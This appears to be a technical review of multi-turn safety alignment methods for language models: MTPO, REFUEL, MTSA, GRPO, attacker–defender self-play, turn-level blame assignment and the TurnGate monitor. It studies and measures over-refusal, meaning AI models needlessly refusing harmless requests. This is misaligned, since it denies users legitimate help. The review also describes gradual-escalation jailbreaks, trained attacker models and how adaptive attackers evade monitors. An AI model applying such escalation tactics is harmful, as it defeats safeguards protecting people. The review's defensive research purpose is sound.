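Covariate shift is a mismatch between the inputs a model trains on and the inputs it receives in use. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, describe how it arises in conversations. The usual method trains only on the last reply of each conversation in a dataset and treats everything before it as context. Some other model wrote the earlier replies. In use, the trained model writes them itself, so the conversation histories soon stop resembling those in the dataset.

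Suppose the dataset comes from a model that always supplied the blank sick note, and a developer trains a new model to ask what the form is for. No conversation in the dataset contains that question, so the new model has had no practice responding to users' answers, including plausible lies.

The mismatch grows with every turn. If training changes the substance of one reply in five, then by the fifth turn about 59% of histories contain at least one reply the old model would not have given ($1 - 0.8^4$). The problem is especially serious for safety because multi-turn attacks exploit a history that the model helps to build, as Li and colleagues note in their work on TRACE.

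Letting the model write all of its own replies removes only part of the shift. A scripted user still won't react to the question about the form, and may thank the model for a document it never supplied. A user model can react, but its reactions will resemble those of real users only if the developer has built it well.

### MTPO: learning from comparisons of whole conversations

The loop needs a score, but people often find it easier to say which of two conversations went better than to score either one. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) introduces MTPO (multi-turn preference optimization) for this case. A preference model takes two complete conversations that started from the same prompt and returns the probability that the first is better. During training, the current model produces both conversations, so it is compared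 with itself.

Let $Q_k(h,a)$ be the chance that a conversation continuing from history $h$ with reply $a$ beats a fresh conversation by the current model $\pi_k$, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The update is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid h) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)^{\alpha\eta}\;\pi_k(a \mid h)^{1-\alpha\eta}\; e^{\eta\, Q_k(h,a)},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\alpha$ sets the pull toward the reference model. Replies that lead to winning conversations become more likely. Shani and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to a Nash equilibrium, which here means a model that no other model beats more than half the time once the penalty counts. The proof covers exact updates at every possible history. In practice, they approximate the update with a policy network and a critic.

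Their main test, Education Dialogue, does not involve harm. A teacher has to explain a topic to a student without knowing at the start how the student prefers to learn, for example through class discussion. As in the sick note conversation, the value of a reply depends on how the other side reacts. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original conversations and labelled which of two was better. The researchers then trained small T5 models to play the teacher and the student.

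The experiments compared training on whole conversations with two single-turn baselines. In one, the judge compares two replies to the same history and estimates their effect on the rest of the conversation. In the other, the conversation continues to its end from each reply, forming a branch pair, and the judge compares the endings. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which Gemini Ultra preferred the first method's conversation. The single-turn method in the table is the baseline that uses the judge's estimates. MTPO-τ is a variant in which a blend of the current and reference models generates the training conversations.

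| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MTPO-τ against fine-tuning only | 91.4 | 95.9 |
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 72.3 | 93–95 |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2 | 86.1 |
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8 | 82.0 |

(The range reflects two published figures for the same comparison that do not add up to 100%.)

With a smaller model as judge, RLHF on branch pairs surprisingly won only 48.5% of comparisons against RLHF on the judge's estimates, so continuing the conversation to its end after each reply brought no improvement. MTPO-τ beat RLHF on branch pairs 63.4% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that estimates of where a reply leads go out of date as training changes the model that continues the conversation. If so, developers who use branch pairs need to generate new ones regularly.

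In a second test, a car dealer negotiates with a customer, and the sale price provides a true score. Reinforcement learning on the price reached 58.4, while MTPO reached 57.1 using comparisons based on the same prices. When the reward model and the preference model both learned from a fixed set of comparisons, MTPO reached 58.6 and RLHF 53.2. Using comparisons instead of the price therefore seems to lose little information. However, the models are tiny by current standards. The judge in the teaching task also supplied the training labels, so the win rates partly measure how well each method learned that judge's preferences.

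### REFUEL: fitting the difference between two futures

REFUEL, a method from Gao and colleagues, uses scores instead of comparisons and needs no critic. It trains the model so that the probabilities it gives two replies to the same conversation history reflect how much better one reply is than the other.

Suppose that $\pi_k$ is the model at the start of a round and that the developer wants the highest expected final score, minus a penalty for moving away from $\pi_k$. As in the derivation of DPO, the best next model multiplies each reply's old probability by an exponential and divides by a normalizing term:

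$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid h) = \frac{\pi_k(a \mid h)\, e^{\eta\, Q(h,a)}}{Z(h)}.$$

Here $Q(h,a)$ is again the expected final score after reply $a$, and a larger $\eta$ allows bigger changes. Let $s_k(a) = \log \pi(a \mid h) - \log \pi_k(a \mid h)$ be the change in a reply's log-probability since the round began. Taking logarithms and subtracting the equation for a second reply $a'$ removes $Z(h)$:

$$\tfrac{1}{\eta}\big(s_k(a) - s_k(a')\big) = Q(h,a) - Q(h,a').$$

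Nobody knows $Q$, but the model can continue from each reply to the end of the conversation and obtain two final scores, $G$ and $G'$. REFUEL puts these in place of $Q$ and minimizes the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\tfrac{1}{\eta}\big(s_k(a) - s_k(a')\big) - (G - G')\Big)^2\Big].$$

The score gap between a single pair of endings is very noisy, but least squares fits the average gap over many pairs. In the earlier example, the conversation ends in harm 60% of the time after the blank form and 30% of the time after a question. Preference labels from single pairs of endings were often wrong there, but if a safe ending scores 1 and a harmful one 0, the gap averages 0.30, which is the true difference. The user can also behave as randomly as real users do, because both replies share a history and the randomness afterwards averages out.

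To build the training data, Gao and colleagues sample a conversation length of one to five turns, then a turn within that conversation. The current model talks with the user model to the end, returns to the chosen turn, gives a second reply and continues from there. Returning is easy because a language model needs only the text of the conversation up to that point. Only the two replies at the chosen turn receive gradient, and the rest of each continuation is used to evaluate them.

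To separate the effects of the method's two ideas, Gao and colleagues varied who had written the conversation histories and whether training covered only the last turn or any turn. They trained Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-70B as the simulated user and used the same squared-error loss throughout. GPT-4 then compared each model's replies with those of the untrained model in 500 new conversations. The figures are win rates in percent.

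| Histories | Turns trained | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the dataset | Last | 60.0 | 51.6 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| From the current model | Last | 55.2 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| From the dataset | Any | 58.3 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| From the current model | Any (REFUEL, second round) | 55.2 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Each change added nearly three points on average, and together they added about five. With 500 conversations, a single win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the gain from each change is less certain than the total gain. The pattern across turns fits the covariate-shift explanation well. The model trained on other people's histories does best at the first turn, where there is no history to mismatch, and falls behind by the fifth.

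Gao and colleagues also report that their 8-billion-parameter model outperforms Llama-3.1-70B by three to four points at turns four and five of a conversation, although the larger model leads at the first three turns and on average.

REFUEL still had the highest win rate when the user's questions came from a dataset and did not depend on the model's answers. On conversations from Anthropic's HH data, it beat the untrained model 82.8% of the time, compared with 78.6% to 80.2% for the other three versions. A model therefore benefits from writing its own side of the conversation even when the user cannot react.

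In theory, REFUEL can match any model whose conversations are covered in training, but the guarantee weakens as that model's typical histories become rarer in the training data. This matters for safety because if the current model never asks what a blank form is for, no rollout will include that question, and the model cannot learn from training that asking leads to a better ending.

### MTSA: adding safer replies by hand

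*MTSA* (multi-turn safety alignment), by Weiyang Guo, Jing Li and colleagues, applies REFUEL's loss to harmful requests and adds a way around this obstacle. Over three rounds, it alternates between training an attacking user model and training the target model. Each round uses 600 harmful goals drawn from a pool of 2,073 and 1,000 harmless prompts drawn from a pool of 3,000. The target's part of each round works as follows.

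1. The user model pursues a goal with the target model for up to five turns.
2. At a turn where the target gave a harmful reply, the target writes a second reply under an added instruction to be safe. In later rounds, when the target has become safer, it simply samples several replies without the instruction.
3. The conversation continues to its end from each reply.
4. A reward model, ArmoRM, scores the endings for both safety and helpfulness.
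5. The team keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring versions as a pair and trains the target to match the gap between their scores.

The loss as printed has its square in the wrong place. It covers only the gap between the two rewards, which does not depend on the model, so minimizing it would just make the first reply ever less likely, whatever the rewards. The team's description and derivation call for least squares, which is REFUEL's loss:

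$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MTSA}} = \Big(\tfrac{1}{\eta}\big(s_k(a) - s_k(a')\big) - \big(R - R'\big)\Big)^2,$$

where $R$ and $R'$ are the rewards for the two endings.

Suppose the conversation ends with a reward of 0.8 after the safer reply and 0.2 after the riskier one, so the target gap is 0.6. Partway through training, the scaled log-ratio gap, the first term inside the square, is 0.3. The squared error is $(0.3 - 0.6)^2 = 0.09$, and the gradient raises the safer reply's probability relative to the other. The gradient is zero at a gap of 0.6 and reverses direction above it. DPO would keep widening the gap, though more and more weakly, because a preference label only records which reply is better. If both endings score 0.8, the target is zero and the pair leaves the balance between the two replies unchanged.

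The size of this probability shift depends on $\eta$. With $\eta = 1$, a gap of 0.6 multiplies the odds of the safer reply over the riskier one by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8, in that round. With $\eta = 10$, the factor is about 400.

The fifth step exaggerates the gap between replies because it chooses the ones with the best and worst endings. Even when the replies are equally good, this selection produces a gap from differences in the user's behaviour alone. REFUEL takes two replies at random, so its average gap is correct. Scoring each reply on a second, fresh continuation would correct the exaggeration but require more generation.

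### What MTSA achieved in its own tests

The MTSA team trained two models of 7 billion parameters. The table shows results before training and after the third round. All figures are percentages except for MT-Bench, which scores chat quality out of 10.

| Test | Zephyr, before | Zephyr, after | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks: MTSA's user model | 74.5 | 23.5 | 50.5 | 24.0 |
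| Harmful replies: CoSafe (conversations) | 41.2 | 18.8 | 39.4 | 15.4 |
| Harmful replies: BeaverTails | 24.5 | 11.5 | 21.5 | 10.4 |
| Harmless prompts refused: XSTest | 28.3 | 23.1 | 34.0 | 25.2 |
| Chat quality: MT-Bench | 6.76 | 6.78 | 5.64 | 5.57 |

The first row was measured with the same user model that the target had trained against. MART, an earlier method that alternates between attacker and defender on single messages, ended at 48.5% and 36.5% in that row, but its models had not been trained against this attacker. CoSafe gives a fairer comparison, and MTSA led MART there by about eight points on Zephyr and seven on Llama-2.

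The best evidence comes from two attack families that MTSA did not train on. ActorAttack's success rate on Zephyr fell from 43.5% to 24.5% after one round, 17% after two and 12.5% after three. Red Queen's fell from 57.5% to 31%, 24.5% and 19.5%. For both attacks, more than half of the total improvement came in the first round. The team did not publish these figures for Llama-2.

The evidence on over-refusal is contradictory. The table in *MTSA* shows that needless refusals on XSTest fell after training, by five points on Zephyr and nine on Llama-2, but the text cites a separate chart and reports a 5.62% increase. When Ma and colleagues retrained the method on the same data as competing methods, needless refusals rose steeply on one model and barely on another.

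MTSA takes modestly more computation than training on only the last turn. The team estimates that last-turn training uses 1,792 tokens, while MTSA trains on 1,176 and generates another 982 for the continuations, for a total of 2,158, or 20% more. (*MTSA* gives 17%, which is the difference as a share of the larger total.) Generating a token takes less computation than training on one, so the real difference may be smaller. The estimate excludes scoring the endings and training the user model, and the team lists sampling time as a limitation.

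MTSA also reports higher win rates for safety and helpfulness than supervised fine-tuning or DPO. But the tests do not include a new user model trained against the finished target, which would show whether the target had become safer in general or had mainly learned to handle the user model it was trained with.

### Multi-turn GRPO

REFUEL and MTSA compare two continuations from one point. Multi-turn GRPO compares whole conversations from the start. For one goal, the model has a group of $N$ conversations, and each conversation's advantage is its score relative to the others:

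$$A_i = \frac{G_i - \text{mean}(G_1, \dots, G_N)}{\text{std}(G_1, \dots, G_N)}.$$

*STEP* (2025), a paper on computer-use agents, describes this as a straightforward application of GRPO to several turns. Every token the model wrote in conversation $i$ receives the same $A_i$.

If 4 of 16 conversations end safely and score 1, and the other 12 score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The advantage is then about 1.73 for each safe conversation and −0.58 for each harmful one, so each conversation with the rarer outcome has a stronger effect on the update. Late in training, when perhaps only one conversation in 16 ends in harm, its advantage is −3.87 and the others each have an advantage of 0.26.

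If all 16 conversations receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This becomes common as training succeeds. At a harm rate of 2%, about 72% of groups of 16 contain no failure. The figure is 92% for groups of four, the size that *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) used to train a model to ask clarifying questions. A developer can use larger groups, drop the goals that the model always handles well, or use graded scores that separate safe conversations by helpfulness.

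He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, write out the full objective for an agent that plays Minecraft. In the notation used here, with $T_i$ turns in conversation $i$ and $|a_{i,t}|$ tokens in the reply at turn $t$, it is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{1}{|a_{i,t}|}\sum_{j}\min\big(\rho_{i,t,j}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t,j},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right],$$

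minus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. The ratio $\rho$ compares a token's probability under the updated model with its probability when the model generated the conversation. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in a good conversation gains nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%, and the same limit applies to decreases in a bad one. This keeps one batch of conversations from changing the model too much.

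Dividing by $T_i$ gives every conversation the same total weight, regardless of length. A forgery in a two-turn conversation gets half of the conversation's weight, while one at the end of a five-turn conversation gets a fifth. This is backwards for gradual escalation, because taking more turns to reach the same harm reduces the penalty on each turn.

In the sick note conversation, equal credit means that the harmless first reply, about what a doctor's note contains, gets the same −0.58 as the forgery. This does less damage than it seems to, because if all 16 conversations began with the same reply, the four credits of 1.73 and twelve of −0.58 would cancel. Training makes a good reply less likely only when the reply happens to occur more often in conversations that end badly, which is common when there are few conversations.

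*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) raises a related objection. The group average estimates the expected score at the start of a conversation, but the expected score changes as the conversation goes on. Suppose the average score is 0.75, but the model refuses only half the time once it has supplied the blank form and the user has asked for the forgery. Measured from that point, a refusal is 0.5 better than expected and a forgery 0.5 worse. Measured against the group average, a refusal is 0.25 better and a forgery 0.75 worse. The paper calls this a bias that grows with the number of turns. It does bias the estimate of each reply's merit, but it lowers both estimates by the same 0.25, and a shift that applies to both replies cancels from the average policy gradient. The remaining effect is mostly noise, which a developer can reduce with more conversations.

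Ma and colleagues avoid the problem in their *ShallowDefend* experiments by applying the gradient only to the final reply. The model writes every reply, so it learns from its own histories, but it is neither rewarded nor penalized for a blank form at turn three. Other methods score each turn separately, including the confusingly named MT-GRPO in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025).

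### Scripted users and users that learn

All of these algorithms need a source of user messages. A script requires few resources and makes runs easy to compare. Ma and colleagues drew their scripts from five attack families and mixed in an equal number of harmless dialogues, matched in form and length.

Unlike a script, a frozen user model reacts to what the defender (the model in training) says, but its tactics never change. Once the defender can handle those tactics, nearly every conversation ends safely and GRPO has little to learn from. A user model that trains alongside the defender can keep the conversations difficult. In MTSA, the user model's success rate against the original Zephyr rose from 67% after its first round of training to 74.5% after its third, so the defender faced a somewhat stronger opponent each time. MTSA also rewarded the user model for variety, since a defender that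 always meets the same approach learns to block only that approach.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains both an attacker and a defender with GRPO. It freezes the attacker while the defender learns to answer its messages, then freezes the defender while the attacker learns, and repeats. The defender earns reward for safe replies and loses it both for answering harmful requests and for refusing harmless ones. Half of the 30,000 training prompts are harmless, and the attacker rewrites those too.

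At the game's equilibrium, the defender provably answers every possible message safely, provided that a safe answer always exists. The proof assumes that the defender gives its best answer to every message, including those the attacker never sends, which no finite training run can guarantee.

The benefit of an attacker that keeps learning is less clear than it may seem. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) found that a defender trained against a fixed attacker soon became almost perfectly harmless against it, but overfitted and did not generalize to unfamiliar tests. When Wen and colleagues froze their attacker, the defender was safer on the adversarial part of WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. It did worse elsewhere, as the results for Qwen2.5-7B show, in percent.

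| Training | Successful attacks (WildJailbreak) | Harmless prompts answered (XSTest) | Wins on general instructions (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Learning attacker | 19.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

MAGIC's reward may explain this. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, so the attacker also gains when the defender refuses a harmless request. It can therefore learn to make harmless requests look suspicious, which gives the defender practice with the cases that safety-trained models tend to get wrong. A frozen attacker can't learn this. On this evidence, the main benefit of a learning attacker in MAGIC is less over-refusal, and the two studies have conflicting results on whether it also makes the defender safer.

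Training an attacker against several defenders at once may make it more useful. After preliminary runs with a single defender, *GPT-Red* (2026) trained one attacker against a varied set of defenders and found that its attacks became more diverse. The paper also reports that self-play made defenders more robust in held-out tests.

Wen and colleagues describe MAGIC as a multi-turn framework, but in their printed algorithm the attacker writes one message and the defender gives one reply. Accordingly, training against this attacker, which also learns, helped much more with single messages than with multi-turn attacks. On WildGuardTest, a set of single messages, the success rate of adversarial prompts against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. Against X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns, it fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%. The second test is much stricter because an attack counts as successful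 on a goal if any of ten attempts works, but the share of individual attempts that succeeded also fell only from 50.7% to 43.0%.

MTSA trains over several turns, but its user model only learns to pursue harmful goals. A defender that asks what a blank form is for would often be lied to in this training and would rarely meet a user with a legitimate purpose, such as an office manager. It could learn to distrust every answer and refuse even after asking. To make the question useful, the developer also needs user models that have harmless goals and answer truthfully, and a reward that is higher when these users get their form.

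## Deciding which turn should have refused

A conversation that ends in harm usually contains several turns at which a refusal would have prevented the harm. In the sick note conversation, the model could have prevented the forgery by refusing at turn three, four or five. Before training the model to refuse at one of these turns, a developer has to say what makes that turn the right one.

### Three meanings of "should have refused"

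The claim may be that turn three caused the forgery. The forgery is the blank form with the gaps filled in, so it probably would not exist without turn three.

The question may instead be when the model had enough evidence to refuse. At turn three, the model had little reason to suspect the user. At turn five, the user asked it to name a doctor who had never examined them, which left no doubt about the user's intent. Asking this question therefore leads to a later turn than asking what caused the harm.

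Or it may be about the tradeoff between stopping misuse and refusing legitimate requests. A refusal at turn three stops the forger, but it also stops the office manager who needs a sample for the staff handbook. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many users of each kind ask for blank forms, and on how bad it is to help a forger or refuse an office manager.

The questions of cause, evidence and the consequences of a mistake can easily point to different turns. Providing the blank form helps cause the harm, but the request for it gives no evidence of the user's aim. If a user says at turn two that they want to fool their boss and then asks when the pharmacy closes, the model has evidence of the aim, but its answer doesn't contribute to the harm. And if the possible harm is far worse than a forged sick note, the model may be right to refuse someone who is probably honest. Preference data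 tends to blur these differences. When researchers write a warier reply for a turn because it led to harm, they are using an answer about cause to settle the other two questions.

### A threshold for refusing

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the model can estimate at each turn the chance $p$ that the user has a harmful goal. Let a missed harm cost $C$ times as much as a needless refusal. Helping then has an expected cost of $pC$ and refusing has an expected cost of $1-p$, so refusing is better when

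$$p > \frac{1}{1+C}.$$

If a missed harm is ten times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold for refusing is a 1/11 probability of harm, or about 9%. If it is twice as bad, the threshold is about 33%.

| Turn | Chance of a harmful goal | Missed harm costs 10 times as much | Missed harm costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | Help | Help |
| 2 | 5% | Help | Help |
| 3 | 30% | Refuse | Help |
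| 4 | 80% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 5 | 100% | Refuse | Refuse |

Two developers who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about whether the model should have supplied the blank form.

The probabilities also depend on who uses the system. In this example, the odds of a harmful goal rise by a factor of 21 between turns one and three. If half of all users had harmful goals at turn one, as they might in a balanced training set, the same evidence would raise the probability of a harmful goal to about 95% by turn three. A model that learns its estimates from such a set could treat a request for a blank form as near proof of bad intent.

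The formula also assumes that every turn is the last chance to refuse, which is usually wrong. If the model supplies the form, it can still refuse at turn five, and the forger leaves with only a blank form. Suppose the blank form does a tenth as much harm as a finished forgery. Even if a missed harm is ten times as bad as a needless refusal, helping at turn three now has an expected loss of $0.3 \times 10 \times 0.1 = 0.3$, against 0.7 for refusing, so the model should help.

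That argument only works if the model will refuse later. If it complies at turn five 40% of the time, supplying the form leads, on average, to 46% of the full harm ($0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.4$). The expected loss from helping rises to 1.38, and refusing at turn three is again the better choice. The case for refusing early is therefore stronger when the model's later refusals are less reliable, and a developer who makes those later refusals more reliable also weakens the reason for refusing office managers.

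### How researchers assign the blame

Training methods seldom estimate any of these costs. Most use a simpler rule to decide which turns to blame for a bad ending. The table applies five such rules to the sick note conversation.

| Rule | Turns to blame | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Blame the last turn | 5 | None |
| Blame all turns equally | 1 to 5 | None |
| Remove a turn and see whether the harm persists | Probably 3, perhaps 4 | One new final reply per turn |
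| Continue the conversation many times from each turn | Wherever the chance of harm rises most, probably 3 | Many new conversations |
| Find the reply that completes the harm | 5 | A judge who knows the user's goal |

Basic multi-turn GRPO uses equal blame. MTSA continues the conversation from chosen turns, and MUSE's risk score also comes from many continuations.

*Not All Turns Matter* (He et al.) uses the removal rule. It replaces one earlier turn with a note that a round of dialogue is missing, keeps the user's final message, and has the model answer again. If the new answer is harmless, the replaced turn counts as critical. About 47% of the earlier turns in the paper's successful attacks were critical by this test.

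The test takes little compute, but it can go wrong in several ways. If the model supplied the form at turn three and again at turn four, removing either one changes nothing, so the test flags neither. It can also flag a turn for the wrong reason. If the user's last message says "add the dates to it" and the test has removed the form from the history, the model may ask what "it" refers to, and a judge will mark that reply as harmless. The test also removes the user's message along with the model's reply. To decide whether the model should have refused, it would be better to keep the message, replace the reply with a refusal, and see what follows. He and colleagues themselves call the test an approximate proxy, because turns interact and a history with a gap is unlike the model's usual input.

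A language model can also assign blame by reading the conversation. In *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026), a model receives the whole harmful conversation, the user's goal and the turn where the assistant failed. It lists the earlier "support turns", whose information the user reuses or combines at the point of failure. It is instructed to favour turns with concrete details that would remain dangerous even if the conversation were presented as prevention or analysis, and not to choose every turn that looks risky. This method would probably select turns three and four of the sick note conversation, since their text reappears in the forgery. It avoids the problem of gaps in the history, but relies on the model to judge whether the harm would have happened anyway.

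All of these methods work backward from a known outcome, so they can identify what contributed to the harm but not what the model could reasonably have inferred at the time.

### TurnGate: the reply that completes the harm

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, give the completion rule an exact definition. For a user with goal $g$, let $\text{Suff}(h_t, a_t, g)$ be 1 if the conversation, including the reply $a_t$, contains enough information for a capable person to achieve the goal, and 0 otherwise. The turn at which the model should have stopped is

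$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{Suff}(h_t, a_t, g) = 1\},$$

or infinity if no reply ever completes the harm. The definition depends on what the model is about to reveal, so the same user messages can lead to different values of $t^*$. At turn five of the sick note conversation, a general remark about what doctors write would leave the forgery incomplete.

TurnGate is a monitor, run as a separate model with 4 billion parameters. It reads each reply before the user receives it and either passes or blocks it, and a block ends the conversation. TurnGate is not given the user's goal, which is used only in labeling the training data.

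Shen and colleagues treat the choice of when to block as a stopping problem. The monitor earns reward for letting a harmless conversation finish and for blocking a harmful one exactly at turn $t^*$, and loses reward for blocking a harmless conversation, missing $t^*$, or blocking too early. The penalty for an early block can shrink as the block gets closer to $t^*$. With $t^* = 5$, for example, a block at turn three can earn 60% of full credit under a linear rule, 36% under a squared rule, or none.

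Penalizing an early block in a harmful conversation makes sense as a proxy for the harm to honest users, because a block that stops a forger at turn three would also stop honest users who sent the same first three messages. A developer could measure that harm directly by testing the monitor on harmless conversations that begin with the same turns as harmful ones. The harmless conversations here share only topics and vocabulary with the harmful ones.

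The data consists of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. A second model checked that the information was sufficient at $t^*$ and insufficient one turn earlier. The table shows results, in percent, on conversations with new goals.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations passed | Blocked at $t^*$ | Blocked too early | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.8 |
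| GPT-5.2, with instructions only | 82.6 | 13.9 | 7.3 | 78.7 |
| Trained on whole-conversation labels | 60.9 | 28.2 | 62.9 | 8.9 |
| Trained on turn labels, equal weights | 93.0 | 16.3 | 9.8 | 73.8 |
| Trained on turn labels, weighted by reward | 84.0 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 37.9 |
| TurnGate (adds reinforcement learning) | 83.4 | 41.4 | 40.9 | 17.7 |

The monitor trained on whole-conversation labels blocks the largest share of harmful conversations on time or early, at 91%. But it also blocks 39% of harmless conversations, while TurnGate blocks 17% of harmless ones and stops 82% of harmful ones. Labels that only mark a conversation as harmful don't train the monitor to wait before blocking.

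In Shen and colleagues' results, the monitor trained on turn labels with equal weights scores lower than the one trained on whole conversations on all three summary scores. This contradicts their conclusion that methods with turn labels consistently do better. A harmful conversation contains only one turn labeled "block" and a harmless one contains none, so training with equal weights mostly teaches the monitor to pass everything. The turn labels became useful once the weights made the rare mistakes count for more.

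Reinforcement learning then cut the misses by 20 points, but the model stopped only about a third of those conversations at the correct turn and blocked the rest too early. Even TurnGate stops at the correct turn less than half the time, which suggests that the turn is hard to identify without knowing the goal.

The right turn to refuse is also somewhat uncertain. Shen and colleagues note that it can depend on which model judges sufficiency and on what the user already knows. For an experienced forger, the blank form might be enough. The monitor also does worse on subjects it wasn't trained on. When trained on chemistry, it missed 50% of harmful cybersecurity conversations, compared with 21% when trained on cybersecurity. Against an attacker that adapts and tries again after a block, the attack success rate was 26% with the fewest attempts allowed and almost 68% with the most.

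### Separate rewrites for latent-risk and direct-harm turns

He and colleagues trained the model itself and treated different turns differently. Their attacking model produced 4,464 successful conversations from 5,000 harmful requests, and they applied the removal test to find the critical turns. They labelled a critical turn as latent-risk if the reply was harmless on its own and not a refusal, and as direct-harm if the reply was already harmful. They also labelled the last turn of every successful conversation as direct-harm. This gave 2,248 latent-risk turns and 4,777 direct-harm turns. There was only about one latent-risk turn for every two conversations, so roughly half of the conversations or more must have had none.

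A language model then wrote a better reply for each turn. At direct-harm turns, it refused, briefly explained the risk and, where appropriate, offered a safe alternative. At latent-risk turns, it still answered the question but left out details that would make later misuse easier, and stated which uses were legitimate. The original reply became the rejected response in a preference pair, and He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 7,000 such pairs with standard DPO.

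The rewriting model received the attacker's goal only for the latent-risk turns. The pairs for those turns therefore depend on hindsight, like MUSE's early pairs, but they should do less damage than a refusal would. For example, an office manager loses very little by getting the blank form with a warning against forging notes.

The table gives attack success rates in percent and accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

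| Training | ActorAttack | MUSE | He and colleagues' attacker | Average | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 51.6 | 87.8 | 58.6 | 0.342 |
| Imitation of SafeMTData | 3.1 | 9.4 | 28.3 | 13.6 | 0.326 |
| MUSE's preference pairs | 30.8 | 6.3 | 50.9 | 29.3 | 0.328 |
| Direct-harm pairs only | 17.6 | 1.3 | 10.1 | 9.6 | 0.320 |
| Direct-harm and latent-risk pairs | 15.7 | 1.9 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 0.356 |

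(The first average is the published one, but the three rates in that row actually average 62.2%.)

Adding the latent-risk pairs lowered the average attack success rate by 0.6 points. The tests ran three attacks on 159 harmful goals each, so successes fell from 46 to 43 out of 477 attempts. There were three fewer successes with ActorAttack, one more with MUSE and one fewer with He and colleagues' own attacker. If the attempts are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, three times the gain. The second model also trained on nearly 50% more pairs, so even a real improvement might have come from the extra data rather than the choice of turns.

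The difference on GPQA is only about 16 of 448 questions, or roughly one standard error. GPQA also does not measure whether the model refuses harmless requests. He and colleagues say their method avoids over-refusal, but the defence experiment does not test this. They credit the latent-risk pairs with earlier intervention, but their results do not show at which turn either model first became cautious.

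The clearest result is that direct-harm pairs alone produced nearly all of the safety improvement. That doesn't prove that latent-risk turns are unimportant, because the tests count an attack as successful only when a single reply is harmful enough with respect to the original goal. An attack in which the user combines pieces from several milder replies would not count, even though better replies at latent-risk turns ought to prevent this kind of harm.

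### The case for rewarding only the last turn

Ma and colleagues leave the earlier turns out of the training signal. Their model begins every reply with a line on what the user probably wants and whether helping could cause harm, followed by a line stating a decision, and then the answer. A language model produces text in order, so the answer depends on the decision.

Safety training has a known weakness in that it mostly changes the first few words of a reply. A model that starts to answer helpfully tends to continue, and gradual escalation makes a helpful start look natural. Ma and colleagues therefore put an explicit decision at the start of the reply.

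Both of their rewards depend on the last turn. One comes from a judge of the final reply, the other from a rule that checks the decision. With the judge, the model can choose between "comply", "refuse" and "safe-redirect", which means steering the user toward something harmless. Written out, the rule is

$$G = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d_T = d^* \text{ and the model goes on to write a reply,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

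where $d_T$ is the decision at the last turn and $d^*$ is "refuse" for conversations built from a harmful request and "comply" for the others. The rule leaves out "safe-redirect" because both that and "refuse" would be reasonable in a harmful conversation, so there would be no single right answer to check. It therefore cannot teach the middle course that a latent-risk turn may call for.

The model can still refuse at an earlier turn when in use, if what it has learned about last turns carries over.

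Ma and colleagues argue that easy early turns would dominate a reward for every turn, and that in use the important outcome is whether the model complies at the end of the escalation. The second argument fits their training data well, since they replay fixed scripts that lead up to a harmful request. It is less convincing for a user who gets something useful at turn three and leaves.

They then changed one part of the method at a time, using Llama-3.1-8B. Spreading the final reward over all the turns made the model less safe, which they attributed to a weaker safety decision and a push toward complying with everything. This is plausible because in a successful five-turn conversation, the model may write "comply" four times before it writes "refuse", and all five decisions share the reward. Much of the reward for complying should cancel when GRPO compares conversations with the same early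 decisions, so extra noise may also be part of the explanation.

Removing the decision line did the most damage. Safety fell on every test, and the model ended up less safe against human-written attacks than before any training, even though the reward and the data were the same. Removing the line about the user's intent reduced safety much less but led to more needless refusals. Applying the gradient only to the text up to the decision, and not to the answer, made the model more robust but also somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests. Increasing the share of harmful conversations in the training data made the model more robust to human attackers, but it greatly increased needless refusals and made answers much worse. Increasing the harmless share reduced needless refusals only slightly.

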